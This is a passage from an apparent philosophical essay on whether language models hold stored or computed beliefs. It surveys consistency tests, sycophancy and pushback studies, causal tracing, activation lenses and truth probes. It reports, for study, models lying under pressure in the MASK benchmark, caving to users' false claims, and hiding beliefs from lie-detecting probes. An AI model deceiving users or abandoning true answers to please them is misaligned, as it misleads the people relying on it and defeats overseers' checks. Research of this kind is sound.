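The results are less clear if a belief must be available as a reason for other conclusions. Suppose the networks must choose which of the two women gets the last open place in a tournament. A can use its entry as a premise, while B must first build the chain. C might compare the two numbers and pick the player with the larger number, without ever representing "Ines ranks above Noor" as a separate step. Mary could have used the same kind of comparison to decide that she would fit under the bridge.

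On Fodor's theory, only A believes that Ines ranks higher, because only A has a stored item with that content. A dispositionalist need not treat the three alike, because dispositions include how a system would respond to new information. After hearing that Vera has passed Noor, A may still rank Vera below the player in 58th place, while C cannot give that answer alongside its others. A dispositionalist can say that C's dispositions fit together better than A's, and that C is closer to believing that the players are in a certain order, while A only has many separate opinions about pairs.

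### Why network C is neither a store of comparisons nor a reasoner

A stores the comparison between Ines and Noor as a separate entry, but C does not. An engineer could erase that entry and leave A's other 4,949 comparisons intact. The engineer could not remove only that comparison from C, because each number in C contributes to 99 comparisons.

Yet it is awkward to say that C infers the comparison, because an inference has premises and it is hard to say what C's would be. Adding 5 to every number, or doubling every number, would leave all 4,950 answers the same, so we can't tell how good Ines is from the value 0.91 alone. C also never combines other comparisons to reach its answer. B might have every link between Ines and Noor without having put them together, in which case it has only a disposition to believe in Audi's sense. C can't be in that position, because its numbers fix the order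 of every pair as soon as they are set.

The subtraction doesn't show that C is reasoning, either. A neural network's layers work largely by multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results. Subtracting Noor's number just means giving it a weight of −1, and A needs the same kind of arithmetic to find the right entry among 4,950. If arithmetic were enough for inference, a network could never retrieve anything without also making an inference.

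The choice depends partly on what C's numbers represent. Chalmers describes two principles that theories of representation use. The first is that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, roughly what it varies with in the world. C's numbers are higher for stronger players, so Ines's number might represent how strong she is. Then C has two premises after all, one about each player, and concludes from them that Ines ranks higher. The second principle is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. C uses its numbers only to compare players, which suggests that together they represent the ranking. Then C already has the whole ranking, as someone might have a map, and the subtraction reads off part of it. Chalmers notes that theories increasingly appeal to both principles, which is sensible in general but doesn't help with C, where the two give different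 answers.

A thought log of C could therefore contain either 4,950 standing beliefs about pairs or 100 standing beliefs about how strong each player is, with each comparison added only when someone asks for it. Both logs fit everything C does and every number inside it. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises this kind of worry about thought logging in general, arguing that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit a system's behaviour and internal organisation equally well. There would then be no unique log to recover, and what researchers wrote down would depend partly on how they chose to interpret the system.

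The choice between the two logs matters little for C. A reader who knows how C works can predict the same answers from either log, including the answers after Vera's climb. The choice would matter more if two equally good logs listed different desires for a system, since its overseers might then expect different actions depending on which log they used. The example of C doesn't show that this can happen.

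A large language model may well use more than one of these methods. Its training text probably states many times that Everest is higher than K2, so the model could have stored that comparison as A would. It may never have seen K2 compared with a particular hill in Scotland, so it might recall the two heights and compare them, or use something like C's numbers, with a rough value for each place's height. To find out how the model reached its answers, researchers would have to examine its internal computations, or teach it a new height and see which other answers changed.

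## Evidence from asking a model the same thing in many ways

Researchers can also question a model much as Converse questioned voters, by asking about the same matter many times and comparing the answers. This doesn't require access to the weights, which many companies keep secret. A model is in one respect easier to study than a voter, who may form an opinion in the first interview and repeat it in the second. A model normally starts every conversation from the same state, so its answer in one conversation doesn't influence its answer in the next.

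### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether an observer can predict a model's answers by assuming that it has a definite degree of belief. In one case, they gave models the medical profile of a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. They asked, among other things, how likely he was to have chronic kidney disease, whether to screen him for it, and whether to accept a bet on it. If a model has a degree of belief about whether he has the disease, all of these answers should reflect it.

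They put sixteen questions to each model about each case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a judgment on a five-point scale, and thirteen asked for a decision between two options. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three:

- screen the man if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent;
- accept a bet that wins 4 points if he has the disease and loses 1 if he doesn't;
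- decide whether to screen him, given that missing a real case costs four times as much as screening a healthy person.

For someone with degree of belief *p*, the bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 0.2. The third question has the same cut-off, so a consistent decision-maker would give the same answer to all three.

The study covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three areas. Two of the areas were Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to forecast.

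Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each model's answers about a case depended on a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. The probability a model stated would scatter around *z*. For each decision, the log-odds of choosing "yes" would be *a* + *b* × (the log-odds of *z*), where *b* is positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Any other influence on an answer had to be specific to that question. These restrictions matter because without them, a single number with enough digits could encode any set of answers, given a complicated enough decoding rule. Wilder similarly writes in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

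They estimated *a*, *b* and the rest from most of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred *z* from a model's three probability judgments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the same in reverse. They measured how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, while those for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference.

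For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a type of question or subject area that the researchers had left out when fitting their equations. Weaker models were often more reluctant to say yes when the same decision was framed as a bet. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, so asking such a model for a probability is a good way to measure its current degree of belief.

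That degree of belief can change while the model reasons. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about a case five separate times without asking for a number, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. The piece of reasoning that preceded an answer accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. It shouldn't have mattered if the reasoning had only stated an opinion the model already had. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, so the weights push a model towards a certain opinion without fixing it.

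All sixteen prompts included the facts of the case and an instruction to reason before answering. The weights presumably contained general knowledge, such as that kidney disease is more common in old age, but they very likely contained no opinion about this man. The coherence Smolin and Wilder found is good evidence of belief, but mostly of beliefs the models formed after reading the prompt.

### Asserting without believing

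*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) deliberately gives models a reason to misreport, which Smolin and Wilder did not. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a factual claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). A "pressure prompt" gives the model a task that a false statement would help with, such as drafting a press statement for someone with something to hide. The researchers ask about the claim separately, in neutral terms, to find out what the model believes.

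The researchers ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions about related details. A second language model identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions. If the neutral answers conflict, or the tested model doesn't know, they record "no belief". They count a statement made under pressure as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent neutral answer. They score accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the truth, so a model that is sincerely wrong counts as honest but inaccurate. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic result 86.4 per cent of the time.

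Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63 per cent of the prompts.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The lower honesty is partly because larger models passed the consistency checks more often, and a model that fails them is labeled as having "no belief" and cannot count as lying. The link between size and dishonesty was weaker when the researchers left out the "no belief" cases, and it disappeared in the version with ten runs.

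These results show why an assertion is not enough to establish a belief. GPT-4o said one thing about poverty when drafting a press statement and the opposite when answering a neutral question. If each assertion established a belief, its belief would have changed with the task. It is simpler to say that it had one opinion and wrote something else because the task called for it. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6 per cent of cases.

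The method has a gap when the model has to work out an answer. The neutral questions and the pressure prompt are in separate conversations that share only the weights. Calling the press statement a lie assumes that the belief found in one conversation was also present in the other. This is reasonable if the weights store the answer. But a model that has to work out the answer may not have done so while drafting the statement. It would then have contradicted only a belief it would have formed if asked. The follow-up question can't rule this out, since it may prompt the model to work out the answer for the first time. Many of the claims in MASK are well-documented facts, so the gap probably affects few of its results. It would matter more in a test of honesty about questions that take reasoning.

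### Rewording and repeating the question

A model with a settled belief should give the same answer when a question is reworded. Researchers often use one model to paraphrase the questions they use to test others. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five versions of each of almost 54,000 test questions, instructing it to keep the meaning and avoid negations.

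Repeating a question word for word is a much weaker test than rephrasing it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports on models that use a series of images to score progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers sent the same request ten times, and 0.52 when they paraphrased the instruction. These were not factual questions, but the result shows that a model can repeat an answer reliably even when the answer depends on how the request is phrased.

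Wording does not always matter much. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), at least 93.8 per cent of paraphrased prompts led to an equivalent estimate. But moving the evidence to the front of the prompt, without changing its content, lowered the share to as little as 70.8 per cent.

Repeating a question is least informative when the software always picks the most probable token, because the same prompt should then produce the same answer however the model arrives at it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used this setting to study 81 trivia questions that the small model Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice. The model got all 81 wrong again in a new chat, but the setting made this almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence of stubborn false beliefs. When Tran instead invited the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident, it abstained on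 94 per cent of such questions, much as people stopped giving opinions on the invented Public Affairs Act once they were offered "don't know" as an answer. It also abstained on 62 per cent of the questions it had got right twice, so abstaining doesn't show that it had no answer.

### Pushing back

A user can challenge an answer with or without suggesting another. Tran tested the two kinds of challenge separately on 200 trivia questions, of which Qwen2.5-7B had answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly.

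| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong, without suggesting another | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

A challenge that named no answer made the model give up many correct answers but rarely led it to correct a wrong one. When the challenge named an answer, right or wrong, the model tended to move towards that answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that an earlier benchmark compared pushback that named an answer with pushback that didn't, which makes the benchmark's results hard to interpret.

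Tran also measured confidence in several ways and found that the measures did not always move together. When the user only asked again, Qwen2.5-7B stated lower confidence but assigned a higher probability to the words of its answer. Tran concludes that these measures cannot all reflect a single underlying confidence, which seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder. But Tran mostly used small models, which Smolin and Wilder also found to be less coherent. The methods differed too, since Smolin and Wilder varied the question, while Tran followed the answer to one question through a conversation.

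Newer and larger models are much harder to talk out of a fact. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, had a user insist on a wrong answer three times in a row. With reasoning switched off, eight current models ended up accepting it in 1.3 per cent of conversations about simple facts.

The researchers also used computer-generated logic puzzles, whose answers the models had to work out. The models accepted wrong answers in 6.4 per cent of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute them, and in 48 per cent when refuting them took 12 or 16 clues.

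This was mostly because they couldn't solve the puzzle. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5 per cent of the time when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5 per cent when they could. When they held out, they often quoted the clue that ruled out the user's answer. Two of the models also did the puzzles, and some sets of equations, with reasoning at its maximum, and did not give in once in nearly 1,200 conversations. One of the two, GPT-5.6 Luna, had solved none of the equations without reasoning but solved 99.4 per cent with it, so it could not have been retrieving the answers it held to so firmly.

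Reasoning does not always protect a model in this way. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), three models that were at first unsure of an answer adopted the user's false belief more often with reasoning on. The type of pressure may matter too. Yang and colleagues found that appeals to authority or emotion worked no better than plain repetition. But in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images and text, results varied about twice as much between types of pressure as between wordings of the same type.

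Some of a model's answers change more easily than others it rates as equally probable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, suggest that this depends on the model's other beliefs. A model may be as sure that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, but if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is less stable. To measure a belief's stability, they take the other claims the model doesn't reject, suppose each in turn is true, and calculate the share that leave the belief probable enough to still count as one. They tested 12 models on three subjects, and in 30 of the 36 combinations the less stable beliefs shifted more under repeated challenge. They used probes to estimate the probabilities, giving the model sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". The model processes each sentence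 anew, so the measure doesn't show whether it had already stored *P*.

### Why consistency does not show storage

Suppose that someone asks a model a yes-or-no question in ten different wordings, and it gives the same answer every time. To see how much this tells us, we can invent some figures. Say that the model would be this consistent with probability 0.95 if it had stored the answer, and with probability 0.93 if it worked the answer out afresh each time. If we started out thinking the two equally likely, the probability that it had stored the answer is now

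0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.93) ≈ 0.505.

Ten matching answers raised the probability of storage from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent. If the model had contradicted itself, the probability would have fallen to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.07), or about 42 per cent, which is a larger change but still weak evidence.

Testing more questions of the same kind adds evidence only slowly. Even if we knew that the model had stored either all of the answers or none of them, it would have to pass 104 questions in a row before we could be 90 per cent sure that it had stored them. A model that had stored them all would do this only about once in 200 attempts. Comparing overall pass rates would be more practical, but nobody knows what rates to expect. Answers the model works out could even pass more often than answers it has stored, since a model may well add small numbers more reliably than it recalls an obscure fact.

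The real figures from Yang and colleagues are similar. Their models held out in 98.7 per cent of conversations about simple facts and 96.5 per cent of those about hard puzzles they could solve. If we treat the facts as stored and the puzzle solutions as computed, and again start from even odds, holding out raises the probability that an answer was stored to 50.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the questions differed in other ways too.

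A model that answered at random would give the same answer to all ten wordings only about once in 500 attempts, so consistency is good evidence that something in the model systematically produces the answer. A dispositionalist may say that this consistency is all that belief requires. But it does not show whether the model had the answer before it was asked or only the means to work it out.

To tell stored answers from computed ones, researchers need a test with very different success rates for the two, such as switching off reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna's failure on the equations without reasoning is strong evidence that it normally works out the solutions. Success would be weaker evidence that a model had stored the answers, because it can also compute some answers in a single pass.

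### What a changed answer shows

If rewording a question changes a model's answer without giving it new information, the model probably has no settled belief about the exact claim. But the new wording may instead have changed the question slightly, or the answer may be in the weights but hard to retrieve.

Giving in to a user is more ambiguous. The model may have changed only what it asserts, as in MASK, or it may have changed its belief, as it sometimes should. If the model assumed that a user's flight leaves at six and she says it leaves at seven, the model should believe her. Asking again in a new conversation would not show which had happened, because the weights have not changed and the original answer will probably return either way. A better test is whether the model relies on the new answer in a later task in the same conversation, for instance when the user asks what time to leave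 for the airport.

A prompt can also give a model reasons for an answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with reasoning switched off. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it a short argument for one of the wrong options and asked again. They did not say that a user disagreed or apply any other social pressure. The steadiest model abandoned 17.5 per cent of its correct answers, and the least steady, Llama 3.1 8B, abandoned 97.3 per cent. On average, one-sentence arguments changed answers about as often as ten-sentence ones. Models were more likely to switch when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session.

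After reading such an argument, a model may believe the wrong answer, but the belief came from the prompt. A prompt can also give a model a correct belief it did not have before, for example by naming the right answer or describing a patient's symptoms. Researchers looking for standing beliefs should therefore keep their questions short and leave out anything that bears on the answer. Even then, a bare question such as "Is Lyon east of Bordeaux?" may lead a model to work out the answer on the spot.

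## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation while it produces its answer about Lyon and Bordeaux, change some of them partway through, and see whether the answer changes. This can reveal which parts of the computation an answer depends on, as well as information that the answer leaves out.

### Breaking a fact and bringing it back

Causal tracing looks for the activations that a factual answer depends on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, with 1.5 billion weights. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". The researchers compare three kinds of run:

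1. In the clean run, the network processes the sentence normally while they record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The network can no longer tell what the sentence is about and will probably get the city wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried something the answer needed.

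The restoration run was repeated for different tokens and layers. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, almost half.

That location is informative because the network processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Needle" can't depend on the words that follow, "is in downtown". Meng and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward modules in the middle layers, which process one token at a time, respond to a name by producing remembered facts about the thing it names. They suggest that attention modules, which move information between tokens, then copy those facts to the end of the sentence. In support of this, restoring only the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6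 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. If they are right, the network resembles a person who thinks of Seattle on hearing the Space Needle mentioned, whatever question follows.

But causal tracing may not locate a stored fact. The noise hides which building the sentence is about, so restoring an activation could bring back the answer just by identifying the Space Needle, while the network looks up the city somewhere else. Meng and colleagues also tried restoring activations while holding the feed-forward modules at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring activations from the lowest layers then no longer helped recover the answer, so the recovery must depend on the modules above them. Those modules could still just be recognising "Space" and "Needle" as the name of one tower. Meng and colleagues also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.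 If so, an average peak in layer 15 is weak evidence of where the network keeps any particular fact.

Tracing also does not distinguish stored answers from computed ones. Suppose someone applied it to the tennis networks by scrambling Ines's name. Restoring the entry for Ines and Noor in network A would bring back the verdict that Ines ranks above Noor, and so would restoring Ines's number in network C, which has no entry for that comparison.

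### Watching a network combine two facts

A computed answer is easier to recognise if it depends on an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models unfinished sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A network could complete this one in a single pass by first identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother.

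They tested each step separately. For the first, they checked whether mentioning "Superstition", rather than something unconnected with Wonder, made the network represent him more strongly. For the second, they checked whether strengthening that representation made the network use its stored information about him better. For some kinds of relation, more than 80 per cent of prompts showed both steps. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, and only that step improved with model size.

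A correct answer to such a question doesn't show that the network took both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a model completing a sentence with the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted the 1984 games. But a model could give that answer without working out the year, just because "United States" often appears near Johansson's name in the training text.

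Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic later traced an example in much more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for parts of the network, with 30 million "features" that often respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. They used it to diagram which features influenced which others on this prompt. In the diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin".

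The diagram describes the stand-in, so the researchers then checked it against the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features active, but the model no longer named a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

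The swap is the clearest example we have of a model computing an answer on request. The prompt still said "Dallas", and nobody had given the network the word "Sacramento". The network produced that answer by applying the rest of its computation, which finds a state's capital, to California instead of Texas. If it had only retrieved a stored link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should not have produced "Sacramento". The network probably stored separately that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and combined these facts when the prompt required it.

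Yet Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also used a direct shortcut. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network picks the next word with the highest score, and "Houston" scores 3. The route through Texas adds 4 to the score for "Austin", and a direct association with Dallas adds 1, so the network picks "Austin" with 5 points. With the association alone, "Austin" would score 1 and the network would pick "Houston". If the association also added 4, either route would be enough. A researcher who suppressed the network's representation of Texas would then see the same answer and might wrongly conclude that the network had never taken the two steps.

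There may be no single answer to whether a model stored or computed even one word of its output. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" may not be a stored belief about the capital, because an association between the two words would also favour "Austin" after "Another large city in Texas besides Dallas is".

It is unclear how typical the example is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present their successes. Even in those cases, their diagrams capture only a small part of what the network does.

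### Concepts that are active but unspoken

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) repeats this kind of swap in newer Claude models and on more questions. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later, averaging over 1,000 texts. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, compares an activation with these patterns to list the words that the network is ready to use.

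For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the network used the intermediate concept to reach the answer. Otherwise, the pattern for "spider" might have contained some of the pattern for "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly.

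The depth at which a concept appears in the network can partly replace the response times that psychologists use. A single pass takes the same time whatever the question, but its steps still happen in order. When Opus 4.5 evaluated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. This order is good evidence that the network was calculating.

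But this may not hold for all two-step answers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether networks generally work through such questions in order, one step per stage. It also examines questions that models get wrong despite answering correctly about each fact involved. On those questions, the model lacks even a disposition to believe the right answer. It is like Cherniak's Smith, who knows about petrol and about matches but does not put the two together.

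The lens also refines the match between activations and occurrent beliefs. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The network must also have had information about the language in some other form, which guided its writing but not its answers.

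If an occurrent belief is one that is active in thought, only the reportable information seems a good candidate. This information is a small share of the network's activity, since the patterns the lens picks out never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. A list of active concepts is also not yet a belief. The researchers acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the network relates those concepts, which is why Chalmers wants a thought log to record whole propositions.

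Erasing these patterns may not reliably separate computed answers from stored ones. When the researchers erased the ten most active patterns at each token, over a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge hardly changed. But the model also did much worse on ordinary trivia questions without answer options. An answer that disappears when the patterns are erased may therefore be one the model has stored but has trouble producing.

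### Reading truth from activations

A truth probe can be trained without knowing the steps by which a model reaches an answer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained one using a method published by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They gave the model LLaMA 30b thousands of statements with known labels, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They recorded the activations at the last word of each statement, in a late layer, because by then the network has processed everything before it. From these activations alone, the probe computed a score between 0 and 1 for each statement, and training adjusted it to bring the scores as close to the labels as possible.

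The probes were then tested on a subject left out of their training. Accuracy ranged from 69 per cent on chemical elements to 97 per cent on capital cities, so the probes had found something that carried over from one subject to another.

The probes' accuracy did not carry over to negated statements. One set of probes was right 82 per cent of the time on scientific statements, but only 37 per cent of the time on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement roughly the same score as the original and be right about 18 per cent of the time, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Training new probes on the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 57 per cent. Levinstein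 and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences. That feature might have been how often the words occur together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" often appear together with or without "doesn't".

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute such failures to the models instead. They trained probes on positive statements in each of six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes failed in all six subjects for Llama 2 7B and succeeded in all six for the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, the bar for success was low, because the probes only had to rank true statements above false ones more often than chance.

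The same study tested whether a probe might create the pattern it appears to find. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B perfectly separated true statements about animals from false ones. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers and trained new probes, these did little or no better than guessing. The information must therefore have come from the model's training.

Even a perfect probe, however, only shows that the activations contain the information, and the network may not use it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require a belief-like representation to affect a model's output as well as being accurate. The Jacobian lens study illustrates the problem, though with concepts rather than truth. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found the pattern that best marked the unstated answer to the first step, such as China, and split it in two. One part consisted of patterns from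 the lens and accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping that part for another country's changed the final answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from influencing the smaller part. Most of what would help a probe to recognise China therefore had little effect on what the model wrote.

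Some evidence suggests that truth probes detect something models use. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on lists of true and false statements and applied them to answers the models had written themselves. The probes' readings often differed from the truth, but they helped to predict whether a model would take an answer back. The paper suggests that the probes track the model's own judgment as it writes. If so, a probe reading that doesn't match the facts might accurately reflect the model's false belief.

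Probes are much less reliable when the context calls for a model to write something false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 replies from three models playing characters who reject well-established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to pick out the falsehoods. A prompt that assigns a role doesn't change the weights, so whatever standing beliefs the model had should still be there, and the probes were evidently sensitive to something other than those beliefs.

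In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and used their written reasoning to check that they held those beliefs. Probes that had worked on models told to lie did far worse on these 13. Another model that read the reasoning identified lies with 82 per cent accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that showed up there. He concludes that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes.

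Many probes also force a choice between "true" and "false", as Bishop's interviewers did when they did not offer "don't know". These probes can't record that a model has no view. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions, and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

### Right answers that a model does not give

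If a model has a standing belief that it fails to express, a probe might find it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases using about 1,700 questions on who a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, sampling 1,000 answers to each question and adding the right answer if it was missing.

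The researchers measured a model's knowledge by how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. If there are 2 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, there are 8 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the score is the share of pairs in which the correct one ranks higher. The researchers ranked the answers from the outside by the probability that the model would write each one, or the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. They ranked them from the inside with a probe that read the model's activations on the question and a candidate answer. They had trained the probe on other questions, so the probe itself couldn't have learned these answers.

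The probe did better than the best outside measure for every model and every kind of question, by a relative 40 per cent on average. For example, if the outside measure ordered half the pairs correctly, a probe 40 per cent better would order 70 per cent correctly. The relative gap was 57 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's candidates scored as follows:

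| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Gemma usually answered "BMW" and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. Across the three models, all 1,000 answers were wrong on 56 per cent of questions. On about one in six of these (9 per cent of all questions), the probe still ranked the true answer first once the researchers had added it. Random ranking would do as well only if there were about five wrong candidates per question,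 and 1,000 attempts would usually produce more.

This looks like a standing belief that something prevents the model from expressing. Gekhman and colleagues compare it to having a word on the tip of the tongue, and it resembles Moore and Botterill's example of Konstantin, whose old friend can pick out his name only from a list. Nobody can work out from general knowledge whom a little-known person married, so if the network really recognises the right name, its weights must contain something specific about that couple.

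But this may not amount to a belief. Suppose a model has stored only that a novelist was Norwegian. If its own guesses at her husband's name are all English or French, the probe could rank a Norwegian name first because it fits her nationality, even though the model doesn't know whom she married. The probe's scores in the table also show that an answer can rank above its rivals and still be doubted, since "Volvo Buses" got less than an even chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8 per cent.

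Checking related facts would help decide between these interpretations. A model that believed the couple were married should be able to use that belief to answer other questions, such as whose surname their children might have. Gekhman and colleagues left such tests for later work, and asked each question in only one wording. Their results show that models can recognise many answers they would not produce, which is good evidence of stored information but weaker evidence of a blocked belief.

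### The prompt as a source of the belief

Researchers must give a network the sentence "Lyon is east of Bordeaux" before a truth probe can detect whether the network represents it as true. Giving it the sentence may produce the belief that the probe records, just as asking a person whether two months in a row have 31 days may lead them to form a belief.

Experiments by Bao and colleagues suggest that the same probe can respond both to answers a network has retrieved and to answers it has just worked out. Their probes for Llama 3.1 8B were trained only on simple statements, but could also tell true statements from false ones when two simple statements were joined by "and" or "or". The network can hardly have stored every such combination, so it must have worked out some of the answers.

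Asking a model a question sometimes creates the state that researchers are looking for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes giving Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When the model had to continue the passage, it broke its own lines in about the right places. No numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any patterns for numbers in the forties with patterns for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty places in the prompt and the model answered "46". The same replacement now changed its answer to "65".

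Before the question, the model was adjusting to the length of the lines, much as a person raises their voice in a noisy restaurant without realising how loud they are. By one of the philosophers' tests, this means it already had a belief about the line length, but by the test of what it could report or reason with, it formed that belief when asked.

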